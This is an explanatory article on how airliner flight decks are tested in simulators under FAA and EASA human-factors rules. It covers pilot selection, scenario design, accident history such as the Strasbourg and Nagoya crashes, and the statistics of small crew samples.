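# How airline pilots test flight decks: simulator evaluation, cockpit automation and human oversight

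## The flight deck, its automation and the people who test it

In a flight deck evaluation, pilots test an airliner's whole cockpit, including its checklists and seats. Crews fly scripted flights, called scenarios, usually in a simulator and often with a failure they haven't been told about. Engineers watch whether the crews can understand and manage the displays, controls, alerts and automation. Manufacturers use the results to correct the design and submit some of them to the regulator as evidence for type certification, the official approval of an aircraft design. Since two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, manufacturers have relied less on their own test pilots for these sessions and more on line pilots, who fly scheduled services for airlines.

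### Two pilots, one of them flying

An airliner's two pilots sit side by side, the captain normally on the left and the first officer on the right. They face hundreds of switches, alerts and displays, according to *Composing the Go-To Human Factors Guide for Flight Deck Enhancements* (2017), from the Volpe Center, a US Department of Transportation research centre. Before each flight, the captain decides who will fly all or part of it, according to *Pilot Flying (PF) and Pilot Monitoring (PM)*, a page in SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety. That person becomes the pilot flying, and the other becomes the pilot monitoring, who follows the state of the aircraft and its systems, handles tasks such as the radio, calls out any departure from the intended path and steps in if necessary.

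This division holds even when a computer is steering. *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance for airlines from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), states that the pilot flying is always controlling the airplane, whether the automatic systems are on or off. The FAA wants pilots to stay responsible for the flight path, and worries that airline policies that deal only with the use of automation can shift that responsibility onto the automation.

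The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) gives an example in which the pilot monitoring a landing approach sees that the aircraft is slightly above the correct glide path and calls "one dot high", a dot being one mark on the instrument's scale. The pilot flying answers "correcting" and brings the aircraft back. If two successive calls get no response, the airline's procedure may have the pilot monitoring say "I have control", take over and abandon the landing.

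The FAA notes in the same guidance that people have difficulty watching for errors that rarely occur, and that their attention lapses in quiet periods as well as busy ones. Pilots are also often unaware that their monitoring has slipped, so people who test flight decks cannot rely only on asking the crew afterwards what they missed.

### Automation, alerts and checklists

The autopilot moves the flight controls to hold a path, and the autothrottle adjusts the engines' thrust. The flight director draws steering cues on the main display, which a pilot can follow by hand. The FAA treats these three together as the flight guidance system in *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014). The flight management system is a computer that holds the planned route and helps the pilots control the aircraft's horizontal and vertical path. According to the FAA (1989), it calculates engine and aircraft performance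 in flight, combines this with the aircraft's position, and sends commands to the autothrottle and autopilot so that the aircraft flies a programmed profile.

Crews can use all, some or none of this automation. On one approach they may let the flight management system steer. On the next, a controller may ask for something that isn't in the programmed route, and the pilot flying will set a heading and an altitude on the autopilot's control panel, or switch the autopilot off and fly by hand.

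The alerting system uses lights, text and sound to get the crew's attention when something is wrong. A warning calls for immediate action, a caution for immediate awareness and action soon after, and an advisory mainly for awareness. One of the best-known alerts is the ground proximity warning, which goes off when data such as speed and height above the ground indicate that the aircraft is about to hit terrain. Before the FAA began to require the warning in 1975, the United States averaged 2.8 accidents a year in which crews flew a sound aircraft into the ground, according to the FAA's online case study *Airbus A320-111*. From 1979 to 1989 there were three such accidents in total. Early versions gave many false alarms. French trials in 1975 produced so many that the French government recommended the system without requiring it.

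Checklists guard against forgetting. Before a normal phase of flight, a pilot often sets the switches from memory, and the crew uses the checklist to confirm the most critical items. One pilot reads an item aloud ("autobrake"), and the other checks it and answers with its actual setting. For a failure, or non-normal event, the checklist sets out what the crew should do. Even with a checklist, a pilot who expects to see a switch in the right position may see it there when it is not, and an interrupted crew can lose its place. The FAA advises a crew that is unsure where it stopped to start the section again.

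### Modes: one control with two meanings

A mode is a state of the automation that determines what it controls and which target it follows. In heading mode, for example, the autopilot turns the aircraft to a compass direction that the pilot has set. A small display called the flight mode annunciator shows the crew which modes are active and which are armed, meaning they will take over once some condition is met. A wrong selection may therefore have no visible effect until some time after the pilot makes it.

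On the Airbus A320 of the early 1990s, pilots pressed a button to switch the autopilot between two descent modes and turned the same button to set the target. In vertical speed mode the target was a rate of descent in feet per minute, and in flight path angle mode it was an angle in degrees. Both targets appeared in the same window with two digits each, so "-33" meant 3,300 feet per minute and "-3.3" meant 3.3 degrees.

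On the evening of 20 January 1992, an A320 of the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg over cloud-covered mountains. The crew meant to descend at 3.3 degrees, which Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* equates to about 800 feet per minute. The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute instead. The lower rate implies a ground speed of about 137 knots, and at that speed 3,300 feet per minute is a path of more than 13 degrees. The A320 left 5,000 feet and struck a mountain at 2,620 feet some 45 seconds later. At the intended rate, it would have lost about 600 feet in that time. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died.

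Investigators thought the crew had very probably set the descent in the wrong mode, though they could not prove it. They thought a fault in the control panel very unlikely. The FAA describes several other problems. The two pilots had never flown together. They left out required callouts and concentrated on lining up with the runway at the expense of the descent. About 30 seconds into the descent, the captain said they needed to watch it, but neither pilot corrected it. Air Inter had not fitted a ground proximity warning to its A320s.

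The flight deck showed the active mode in letters near the number, but the crew very probably did not take this in. The European certification conditions for the A320 required an indication of that kind. In its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (2022, the date of the FAA's online copy; the commission wrote soon after the crash), the French Commission of Investigation objected to mode labels in small letters and digits that a pilot has to look at directly and then decode. It doubted that training was enough, because it could not rule out a similar lapse in cross-checking "whatever the level of training may be". The display later changed to show "-3300" in vertical speed mode, which gives a pilot who expects "-3.3" a better chance of noticing the wrong mode.

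The commission also found that the authorities had put particular effort into evaluating the A320's flight deck, in the air and in simulated flight, before approving it. The approved design still had the weakness. One of the commission's recommendations was a study of how manufacturers could get the best information on what users would probably do with a new design.

### Human factors and type certification

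Human factors is the study of how people perceive, decide and act when using a system, and the design of systems to suit them. In aviation it starts from the fact that even well-trained, healthy and alert crews make mistakes, as the FAA accepts in *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013). Most of these errors do no harm, or somebody catches them in the ordinary course of the flight. Accidents usually follow from several errors and events in sequence. The design of a flight deck can affect which errors crews make and whether they notice them in time.

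During type certification, a regulator checks, among many other things, that the manufacturer has dealt with this. The manufacturer applies for the certificate and has to show that its design complies with the rules, and the regulator decides from the evidence whether it does. The FAA certifies aircraft designed in the United States, including Boeing's, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies those designed in the European Union, such as the A320. Each agency also reviews the other's approvals before its own airlines may fly the type, and the two have aligned much of their guidance on flight decks. Some of the checking happens inside the manufacturer, because a regulator can authorise company employees to find compliance on its behalf, as the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), a trade group, explains in *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based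 Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025).

Manufacturers and regulators distinguish between evaluations and certification tests. In a certification test, the equipment must match the final design and an official from the regulator attends. An evaluation can use equipment that differs from the final design, and usually nobody from the regulator is present. It can still count as evidence if the regulator agrees to that when planning the certification with the manufacturer.

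### Engineering simulators and training simulators

Airline training simulators copy existing aircraft. EASA defines the most complete kind, the full flight simulator, as a full-size replica of the flight deck of a specific type of aircraft. Manufacturers use their own engineering simulators to design aircraft. An engineering simulator typically has a full-scale flight deck, and a pilot flies it in real time, but it may use software models in place of the real onboard equipment, according to Law Insider's *Engineering simulator definition*. Engineers can therefore change a display or an alert and have a pilot fly with it before anyone has built the part. The manufacturer Deutsche Aircraft writes in *Modelling Tomorrow* that the main purpose of its simulations is to give its pilots and design teams quicker results. Manufacturers later pass their simulation models to the companies that build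 training simulators.

Engineers can learn about the airliner from what pilots do in the simulator only as far as the two resemble each other, and while the design is unfinished the resemblance may not be close. Once the design is settled, the FAA lets manufacturers use even a training simulator to check most normal and emergency procedures and their effect on workload, meaning how much of a pilot's mental and physical capacity a task uses. A few checks need the aircraft itself, such as whether cockpit lighting reflects off the displays at night, which depends on the actual lamps and windows.

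For most surprise failures, though, the simulator is the better place to test. Engineers have less control over conditions in a test flight than with any other method, and some failures and kinds of weather are either impossible to find on demand or too dangerous for a crew.

### Line pilots and test pilots

Line pilots and test pilots may behave differently in the same cockpit. A test pilot has usually graduated from a test pilot school, has flown many types of aircraft and knows how to probe the handling and displays of an unfinished one. Test pilots deal with failures routinely, and one who has worked on the design may recognise an alert at once. A line pilot knows an aircraft through an airline's training course, checklists and routes, may have gone years without a serious failure, and has to identify one from what the flight deck shows. Test pilots are therefore well placed to diagnose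 a poor design, but their behaviour is less suitable as evidence of what an ordinary crew will do with it. GAMA regards line pilots as generally the closest stand-in for the eventual users, and advises manufacturers against using test pilots as participants if they helped to develop the design or write the scenarios. To test a surprise failure, engineers want a naive crew, meaning pilots who do not know what the session is meant to test.

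Even a large test programme gives each crew very little time. Boeing's *Airline pilots advance 777-9 human factors testing* (2026) lists 118 days of testing, more than 200 airline pilots and about 70 scenarios for the 777-9, a long-haul airliner that Boeing plans to deliver from 2027. If the crews took turns, each pair of pilots had roughly a day. How much can a few days in a simulator show about decades of service, with crews who are sometimes tired or distracted and who will meet combinations of events that nobody scripted?

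## What the regulations require a manufacturer to show

A manufacturer has to show that trained crews can safely perform every task the equipment is intended for. No regulation sets how many simulator days or scenarios are needed to show this. The United States adopted the requirement in 2013, 19 years after the accident that prompted work on it.

### From Nagoya to a rule on crew error

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people. The first officer had accidentally selected go-around mode, in which the aircraft climbs away from the runway. The pilots pushed the nose down to continue the landing while the autopilot trimmed it up, and the aircraft eventually stalled.

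The FAA then set up a Human Factors Team, with members from NASA and from the Joint Aviation Authorities, the European regulators' joint body at the time. For the FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), the team reviewed airliners from Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker. It found that the usual measures of safety often missed weaknesses that could lead to an accident, so it also studied incidents, pilots' errors and difficulties in training. Concerns about mode awareness came up for every aircraft, and pilots often asked "What is it doing now?" about their automation.

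The team thought that regulators' methods were part of the problem. Part 25, the FAA's design rules for large airplanes, dealt with human performance mainly in terms of workload. Its rule on alerts covered only lights, although airliners already used tones and spoken warnings. One of the team's 51 recommendations was that the FAA should require manufacturers to evaluate new flight decks for errors caused by the design and the consequences of those errors. The team did not want to eliminate all human error, because that would mean removing the flexibility that makes pilots valuable. It also warned that existing methods might not be good enough for these evaluations.

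The FAA began with policy statements. In one, it described a "Human Factors Certification Plan" as an effective way for a manufacturer to agree on its approach early. Meanwhile, an advisory working group looked for gaps in the rules, and in June 2004 it recommended explicit requirements on design and crew error. EASA adopted them in 2006 as CS 25.1302. The FAA proposed its own version in 2011 and adopted it in 2013 as section 25.1302.

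The FAA expected the new rule to change little and counted no extra cost or safety benefit, because manufacturers already met the European requirement or intended to. None of the six organisations that commented opposed the rule, but Cessna, which makes business jets, complained of "highly subjective criteria" and predicted that agencies, and even offices within one agency, would disagree about who had met them. The FAA replied that disagreement came from having no criteria.

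Garmin, which makes avionics, pointed out that most certification projects change an existing aircraft and often don't have to meet the latest rules. The FAA requires them to meet those rules when the change to the flight deck is significant, but it makes exceptions, for instance when the newer rule would not materially improve safety or would cost too much for its benefit.

### The four parts of section 25.1302

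The rule covers equipment that pilots use from their seats to operate the airplane. The manufacturer must show that qualified crews, trained on the equipment, can safely perform all the tasks that go with its intended functions. It must show this for normal and non-normal conditions, and for each item both alone and in combination with the rest of the flight deck. Four lettered paragraphs set more specific requirements, which the FAA explains in Advisory Circular 25.1302-1 (2013).

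Paragraph (a) requires that the crew have the controls and information it needs for its tasks. The FAA told Cessna that a major purpose of the rule is to have the installed systems, rather than the flight manual, supply this information. A pilot should be able to understand a display without having to recall the manual.

Paragraph (b) requires that the crew be able to use those controls and that information. Both must be clear and unambiguous, with a precision that suits the task. Too little precision stops the crew from doing the task properly, and too much can make a display hard to read. Pilots must be able to reach what they need as fast as the situation demands, so a control for urgent use should take fewer steps than one for occasional use. Where safety depends on it, the crew must also be able to see what its actions have done to the airplane. Paragraph (b) addresses designs like the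 A320's descent window at Strasbourg, where "-33" and "-3.3" meant very different descents.

Paragraph (c) requires the equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously and to allow the crew to intervene. Pilots need to know what the system is doing and why, but they don't need to know its computer code. In the FAA's example, a controller clears the aircraft to a new altitude. The crew must be able to see which mode is active, work out the available ways to change altitude, select one and check that the aircraft is responding as expected.

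The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, wanted the FAA to favour designs that keep the crew actively involved in controlling the aircraft. It argued that active pilots detect failures better and intervene sooner. The FAA declined to require this for all systems because of the workload it might create. A manufacturer may therefore give pilots a mainly monitoring role, provided they can still understand the situation, detect a failure and recognise in time that they need to step in.

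Paragraph (d) starts from the assumption that crews will make mistakes anyway. As far as practicable, the equipment must help them manage the errors that one can reasonably expect in service. A designer can do this in several ways:

- help the crew to notice an error and recover from it;
- make its effects evident, so that the crew can still continue to a safe landing;
- discourage it, for example with a guard over a switch;
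- program the system to detect and correct it.

Many airplanes have a guard over the switch that disconnects a generator from its engine, because the crew cannot reconnect the generator in flight. The FAA warns against adding too many protections, since pilots may bypass those that get in the way every day.

Paragraph (d) excludes errors of manual flying skill, reckless or malicious acts, and anything done under violence or threat. The rule as a whole assumes a qualified crew, and the FAA does not expect the design to make up for poor training. Regulators used to approve features known to cause errors on the grounds that training or procedures would deal with them, but the FAA now considers that approach often inappropriate.

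### Workload and alerts

Section 25.1523 is the older rule on the minimum flight crew. The manufacturer has to show that the proposed number of pilots can handle the workload, taking account of factors such as how easily they can reach and operate the controls. It also needs to check how each new system affects workload, both alone and together with the other systems.

A crew can misunderstand its automation without being busy, so a good workload result does not show that a design meets section 25.1302. In CATA's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flight crew*, a joint paper signed in 2022, the US, European, Canadian and Brazilian regulators agree that workload alone is not enough. According to the paper, some manufacturers have looked at little besides workload.

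Since the 1996 report, the FAA has expanded section 25.1322, its rule on alerts, to cover more than lights. Warnings and cautions must now reach the crew through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. Manufacturers must also limit nuisance alerts, which occur when the crew does not need them. Frequent nuisance alerts can lead a crew to dismiss a valid one, and the FAA counts this as an error that the manufacturer must also consider under section 25.1302. An evaluation therefore has to cover whether pilots notice an alert and how they respond.

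### How much scrutiny, and what counts as evidence

The FAA wants a manufacturer to list the features that pilots interact with, relate them to the crew's tasks, and rate them for novelty, complexity and integration. A feature is novel if, for example, it uses new technology, needs new procedures or changes what the crew is responsible for. Complexity is judged from the pilot's point of view, so a knob with several modes is complex even if its electronics are simple. Integration is the extent to which systems depend on one another in ways that affect how the crew operates the airplane. The higher a feature rates, the more rigorous the evidence must be, although a novel but simple feature will probably need less than one that is both novel and complex.

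The manufacturer then matches each feature with the rules that apply and how it will show compliance. In CATA's example, one weather display reaches 300 nautical miles and another only 100. The difference might confuse a crew planning a route around a storm, so the regulators list it as a potential hazard under paragraph (b) and assign it to simulator evaluations. When the FAA agrees in advance to count a piece of evidence, it calls this "certification credit".

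The FAA accepts five general kinds of evidence, alone or in combination:

| Means of compliance | What the manufacturer provides | Example | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of similarity | A comparison with an approved system | A cursor control identical to one on an existing airplane | Two approved features may not work well together |
| Design description | Drawings, a layout description or a design philosophy | A new alert that follows an accepted alerting philosophy | Often needs support from other evidence |
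| Calculation or analysis | A study without pilots using the equipment | Geometry showing that pilots can see out clearly | The FAA may ask for proof that the method is valid |
| Evaluation | Results from a mock-up, laboratory, simulator or aircraft that may differ from the final design | Whether pilots from 1.58 m to 1.91 m tall can reach every control | Depends on how well the equipment represents the flight deck and the tasks |
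| Test | Results from equipment that matches the final design, with an FAA official present | Whether pilots can read a display in the brightest expected light | In flight, testers cannot safely produce every condition |

Cessna's prediction about disagreement proved largely right. In 2018, regulators began work on the joint paper because they were applying the same rule and guidance differently on real projects. In Europe, manufacturers showed most of their compliance during development, while EASA observed and gave credit along the way. The FAA preferred to keep the right to evaluate the final, fully conforming systems. Some other authorities were also wary of giving credit for unfinished equipment. In extreme cases, a manufacturer's whole case could depend on one evaluation at the end, when a serious design problem is hardest to fix.

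According to the joint paper, relying on one final test is generally unacceptable. Regulators may give partial credit for work on unfinished equipment if the manufacturer knows how the equipment differs from the final design and can show that the differences don't affect the results. The paper also describes a scenario-based approach, in which at least three to five crews fly realistic situations and observers compare what the crews do with what the designers expected. The manufacturer can include a failure, a change in the weather or a controller's request that is likely to reveal errors and misunderstandings.

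EASA has since added this approach to its guidance on the rule, AMC 25.1302 (AMC means "acceptable means of compliance"). It proposed a revision in November 2022, which became Amendment 28 and includes a section on how to carry out human factors assessments. In its paper on pilot selection, GAMA cites that section as the definition of the scenario-based approach, which can cover a whole flight, part of one or a single task. In its 2013 circular, the FAA asks manufacturers to include planned scenarios in their proposals but gives much less direction on running them.

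### The 2020 Act and realistic pilot response

After two 737 MAX accidents killed 346 people, the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Congress had previously encouraged the FAA to delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*), but the Act strengthened federal scrutiny. For example, section 108 requires teams of experts from the FAA and other agencies to advise on the certification of new large airliners, according to a summary from Senator Cantwell's office.

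Section 119 deals with manufacturers' assumptions about pilots. If a manufacturer assumes that crews will quickly recognise and correct a failure, it may rate that failure as less severe and accept a higher probability of it. GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023) reproduces the part of section 119 that ordered an expert review of these assumptions. The reviewers had to examine the time allowed for pilots to respond to non-normal conditions, including failures that set off several conflicting alerts. They also had to consider differences in pilots' competence and training around the world. Such a review can recommend changes but does not bind manufacturers.

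The Act also requires safety assessments of flight control systems to consider realistic pilot responses to alerts, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*. The FAA has addressed section 119 in pieces. FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, last updated in November 2024, describes the agency's guidance on flight path management as a step towards meeting some of the section's requirements, but that guidance is for airlines' operations and training. In *System Safety Assessments*, the FAA proposed more consistent criteria for analysing failures across an airplane's systems, and it adopted a final rule in August 2024. That rule sets no standard response time for pilots, and the FAA's list of reforms includes no separate rule on this. A June 2026 proposal to modernise Part 25 mainly concerns matters such as emergency exits, lavatory fire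 protection and propulsion controls, according to AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*.

The FAA's Flight Standardization Board evaluates a new airliner to help determine what training its pilots will need. In late 2021, as section 128 required, the FAA changed the board's process to include airline pilots of varying experience. Their participation can reveal that a task is harder for an inexperienced pilot than the manufacturer supposed. But the board's main concern is training, and the change did not require manufacturers to use airline pilots in their own design evaluations.

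### What Boeing's "updated guidance" probably is

Boeing says the 777-9 is the first of its airplanes for which it has used airline pilots' simulator sessions to help show compliance with the latest human factors rules. It also says the FAA issued updated guidance after the 2020 Act, but it names neither the rules nor the guidance.

The main regulation for the 777-9 is almost certainly section 25.1302. The original 777 entered service in 1995, long before Amendment 25-138 introduced the rule. In a letter to Boeing, Won, an FAA official, referred to the company's plan to bring the 777-9's certification basis (the set of rules the design has to meet) up to the later Amendment 25-146.

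The guidance is harder to identify. FAA's *Human Factors in Aircraft Certification Service (AIR)*, a list of its policies last updated in September 2025, still includes the 2013 circular on section 25.1302 and no successor. The best match is the joint paper the FAA signed in June 2022, which deals directly with showing compliance with the rule. Its link to the accidents is looser than Boeing's account suggests, because regulators had put the subject on their list in April 2018, six months before the first crash. The paper creates no new requirements. If this is the right paper, Boeing measured the 777-9 against a 2013 rule and a later agreement on how to apply it.

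When Boeing announced the end of the evaluations in May 2026, it still had to submit its simulator data to the FAA. The following month, the FAA authorised a further stage of flight testing that includes human factors tests, Aviation Week reported. According to the consultancy JDA Solutions in *Boeing 777X is making good TC progress*, no FAA rule requires airline pilots to take part in certification flight tests. Section 25.1302 refers only to qualified crews trained on the equipment. Under the joint paper, participants should represent the airplane's future users and have a wide range of training and experience, and the regulator has to approve how the manufacturer chooses them.

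## Which pilots take part, and how many

Regulators expect a manufacturer to test its flight deck on people who resemble the airliner's future pilots, but for years there was no detailed guidance on how to choose them. GAMA tried to provide it in a December 2025 paper, following a recommendation that its members had drawn from the 737 MAX investigations. The core team were staff from Boeing, Embraer, Garmin, Gulfstream and Joby. The advice is voluntary, and many of the recommendations are softened with phrases such as "where practical". The companies behind the paper also pay for the pilots who take part in the tests.

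### Manufacturer, line and regulator pilots

Manufacturers employ several kinds of pilot. Development test pilots join a project while it is still a concept. They represent flight crews in discussions with engineers, check the engineers' assumptions about how crews will respond, and help write the scenarios. Production test pilots fly each new aircraft as it leaves the assembly line to confirm that everything works. Customer support pilots help airlines bring new aircraft into service, so they have seen how their crews handle similar types.

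Line pilots come from airlines that fly the manufacturer's aircraft or may buy them. The regulator's pilots check that the scenarios and participants are adequate, then decide whether the results show compliance. Some development test pilots, though company employees, can approve test data on the regulator's behalf.

For development, GAMA suggests that manufacturers turn first to development test pilots, then to production test pilots, customer support pilots and finally line pilots. For certification tests, it suggests roughly the reverse, with line pilots first and development test pilots last. The development order is convenient because test pilots are already on the payroll and can cope with half-finished equipment. But a manufacturer that follows it strictly will not discover that line pilots misread a display until the display is most expensive to change. GAMA acknowledges the benefit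 of involving line pilots early, and would move them up the list when the purpose is to check assumptions about users.

Line pilots mostly contribute by flying while engineers watch. Their opinions count too, but pilots may ask for something that conflicts with a certification rule, and the manufacturer remains responsible for the design.

### Why the author of a scenario should not fly it

A pilot who helped write a scenario knows what will fail and when, and has probably thought about the right response. That pilot's quick reaction doesn't show whether the flight deck would have alerted someone else. GAMA advises against using such pilots as participants. This advice also covers the regulator's own pilots, who may stand in for users only if they had no part in preparing or checking the test plan.

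GAMA's definition of a naive pilot depends on what the engineers are assessing. For a single system, the pilot must not know the test plan or have helped develop the system. For a whole aircraft, the pilot must also never have flown it. A production test pilot who works for the manufacturer can therefore still be naive about a new model.

Pilots can also learn too much about the test on the day. The regulators' joint paper from CATA rules out briefing crews on the failures they will face, or asking their opinion of the scenarios beforehand. A US Senate committee's investigators reported in 2020 that Boeing officials had coached test pilots in a 737 MAX simulator session. Crews should hear at the start that the session assesses the flight deck, not their performance.

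If a manufacturer uses its own test pilots, EASA's *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for Large Aeroplanes (CS-25)* (2023) asks it to make clear that they should behave as line pilots would. It is doubtful that they can, because test pilots can follow a line pilot's procedures but cannot choose to notice a failure later than they otherwise would. *Human Factors Information and Processes* (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024), a review for the FAA, points out that experts process information differently from novices and use different strategies to diagnose problems.

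### Test pilots and line pilots in an A320 simulator

In *Test Pilot and Airline Pilot Differences in Facing Unexpected Events* (2023), Zheng, Lu and colleagues compared eight test pilots with eight line pilots, all A320 captains. Each pilot had half an hour to get used to a full flight simulator in Shanghai, then flew three scenarios from the left seat with an A320 instructor as the other pilot.

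In the first scenario, a flashing light and a spoken warning alerted the pilot to wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, just after take-off. In the second, the tubes that sense airspeed became blocked at 5,000 feet. No alert sounded, so the pilot had to notice that the indicated speed did not match the aircraft's motion. In the third, the horizontal stabilizer, the movable surface at the tail that keeps the aircraft in balance, jammed during the approach and a warning appeared. Zheng and colleagues measured how quickly each pilot responded and how accurately they then flew.

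| Scenario | Test pilots' average response | Line pilots' average response |
|---|---|---|
| Wind shear, with alert | 3.96 s | 4.05 s |
| Blocked airspeed sensors, no alert | 23.38 s | 42.63 s |
| Jammed stabilizer, with alert | 5.54 s | 4.86 s |

When an alert signaled the problem, the line pilots and test pilots responded about equally fast. The line pilots were slightly quicker with the jammed stabilizer, but the difference was not statistically significant. Without an alert, the line pilots took almost twice as long as the test pilots to level the aircraft. The test pilots also held the nose angle more accurately in both climbs. After the wind shear warning, for instance, they were off by an average of 2.3 degrees, compared with 3.6 for the line pilots.

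An evaluation that used only test pilots could make a silent failure look much easier to handle than it is. Testing with line pilots matters most when the crew has to discover a problem without an alert.

The true gap between the two groups could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 26 seconds, the 95% confidence interval calculated from the averages and spreads in the paper. General experience may explain part of the gap, since the test pilots averaged 10,682 flight hours and the line pilots 7,252. All 16 pilots were Chinese men, and the line pilots all came from one airline. None had fewer than 3,000 hours, so the results do not cover new first officers, who might take longer still.

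Zheng and colleagues tested only one silent failure, so they could not separate the effect of the missing alert from whatever else makes unreliable airspeed difficult. They had also told the pilots to deal with unexpected events, so the pilots had more reason to expect them than on an ordinary flight. An instructor sat in the other seat, so the experiment cannot show how long two line pilots would take together, when the second pilot might notice the wrong airspeed first.

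### Choosing the crews

GAMA considers experience one of the most important criteria for choosing pilots, because beginners and veterans may make different errors. It advises manufacturers to include some pilots near the minimum hours for the type and, where practical, some with more than 3,000 hours. The group should include both captains and first officers. GAMA doesn't recommend selecting by age, which mostly tracks experience.

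Other characteristics matter only for some questions. To test whether pilots understand a label, engineers need people with different languages and cultures, and GAMA suggests at least two or three backgrounds where feasible. To test whether pilots can reach a switch, they need people near the shortest and tallest heights that the rules cover. The aircraft a pilot has flown before can also matter, since a pilot may bring habits from one cockpit to another.

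A small group of pilots cannot cover every combination of these characteristics. Two levels of experience, two seats and three language backgrounds make twelve combinations, but five crews have only ten pilots. The manufacturer has to decide which characteristics could affect the feature under test and accept gaps in the others.

GAMA also recommends taking both members of a crew from the same airline. Airlines differ in their callouts and in how they divide tasks. If two pilots from different airlines misunderstand each other, observers may not be able to tell whether the flight deck or the difference in procedures caused the misunderstanding. A manufacturer can still get variety by inviting each crew from a different airline.

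The FAA has had a similar debate about its Flight Standardization Board. Its guidance once did not provide for test subjects from outside the agency. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, agreed that the board should be allowed to use line pilots but did not agree on when or how often. The 2020 Act settled part of the question by requiring airline pilots of varying experience. Under the FAA's *Use of Air Carrier Pilots During Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2023), the manufacturer proposes the pilots and documents how it ensured that their experience varies, and the FAA decides whether to accept them.

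Several of the ten FAA staff Cardosi and colleagues interviewed had reservations about including pilots from foreign airlines. The FAA has no control over their training, so the board may find a poor result hard to interpret. Pilots from some cultures may also be less willing to admit to difficulty. The researchers cite a study in which pilots who spoke English as a second language took longer to respond to malfunctions because they had trouble with technical words in the emergency handbook.

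Those are good reasons for caution when the board is setting training for American airlines, but they matter less in a design evaluation. If an airliner will be sold worldwide, a checklist that slows down many of its future pilots has a weakness, and a manufacturer that invites only native English speakers is unlikely to discover it.

### Training before the session

Section 25.1302 assumes a trained crew, so the manufacturer has to train its participants before testing them. Otherwise, engineers can't tell whether the design or a lack of training caused a crew's error. GAMA sets a minimum of a commercial or airline licence and a qualification on a similar type of aircraft. Nobody is yet qualified on an all-new airliner, so manufacturers can look for pilots of aircraft with similar controls and automation.

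Participants then practise with the new equipment and learn how the session will work, including any rating scales they will fill in. In their joint CATA paper, the regulators also ask the manufacturer to supply draft manuals and checklists early enough for crews to prepare. The amount of training depends on how new and complex the equipment is, and the manufacturer should agree it with the regulator.

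Training can also spoil a test. If an instructor spends an hour on one failure alert, the crew will know what to expect, and GAMA warns against this. Participants may fly the scenarios soon after training, while a line pilot may meet the same failure years after practising it, if at all. Even a well-planned session is therefore likely to show crews performing near their best.

### The confederate pilot

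Sometimes engineers want to study only one of the two pilots. They may then put a "confederate" in the other seat, a pilot who knows the scenario and follows a script. The confederate could, for example, set a wrong altitude so that engineers can see whether the other pilot, who doesn't know the script, catches it. If neither pilot were following a script, engineers might wait many sessions for that error to occur.

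The regulators' joint paper from CATA gives the example of a crew alerting system test that evaluates only the pilot flying. Five different pilots can take that role while the same person acts as pilot monitoring every time. GAMA recommends pairing a confederate with three to five naive pilots and getting the regulator's approval first.

Using a confederate as the second pilot avoids recruiting a second group of pilots and makes the sessions easier to compare. But it removes one of an airliner's main protections against error, a second pilot who is really checking. Five sessions with a confederate show how five individuals respond. Engineers need full crews to find out whether two pilots will correct each other or make the same mistake.

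### What three to five crews can show

The joint paper from CATA sets a minimum of three to five crews for a given set of assessments, and the regulators recommend using as many as practicable. GAMA's target is three to five crews, with more than three for features that are especially novel, complex or integrated with other systems.

If a display would mislead a share *p* of all crews, the chance that *n* crews all avoid the problem is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that engineers see it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With five crews, that chance is 41% if the display misleads one crew in ten and 83% if it misleads three in ten.

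The same formula gives an upper limit on the true error rate when no crew in a test errs. The limit is usually set at the rate that would produce an error-free test only 5% of the time. For five crews that rate is 45%. A display that misleads 45% of all crews would still pass about one such test in twenty, because 0.55 multiplied by itself five times is about 0.05.

| Crews flying the same scenario | Chance of seeing a problem that affects 1 crew in 10 | Chance of seeing a problem that affects 3 crews in 10 | 95% upper limit on the error rate if no crew errs |
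|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 51% | 78% |
| 3 | 27% | 66% | 63% |
| 5 | 41% | 83% | 45% |
| 20 | 88% | over 99% | 14% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 3% |

The 3% in the bottom row is for 100 crews flying the same scenario. The 200 or more pilots who tested Boeing's 777-9 would make about 100 crews, but the 3% applies only to a scenario that all of them flew.

These figures are optimistic because the formula treats the crews as independent and typical of the pilots who will fly the aircraft. Crews from one airline share their training, so a fourth or fifth crew adds less than the table shows. Observers also have to recognise the problem when it happens.

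The way regulators count crews can make the sample even smaller. The three to five crews in the joint paper from CATA include the regulator's own crew if it takes part. A manufacturer that uses three crews may then have only two from outside the agency, and a clean result from those two leaves an upper limit of 78%. EASA gives the usual number as three to five "flight crew members", which could literally mean as few as three people. GAMA takes this to mean full crews, which is the safer reading.

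Small samples are good for finding common problems. One confused crew is enough to show that the confusion is possible, and engineers can ask the pilots what they thought was happening. If a new display would mislead half of all crews, testing three gives an 88% chance of seeing the problem at least once. Large differences also show up in small groups, as they did in the airspeed scenario, with eight pilots in each group.

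Manufacturers can improve their chances of finding a problem by running more rounds of tests. Three rounds, each with five new crews, would give a 79% chance of catching a problem that affects one crew in ten, provided the problem is present in all three rounds. But if engineers change the display after the second round, only the third round directly tests the new version.

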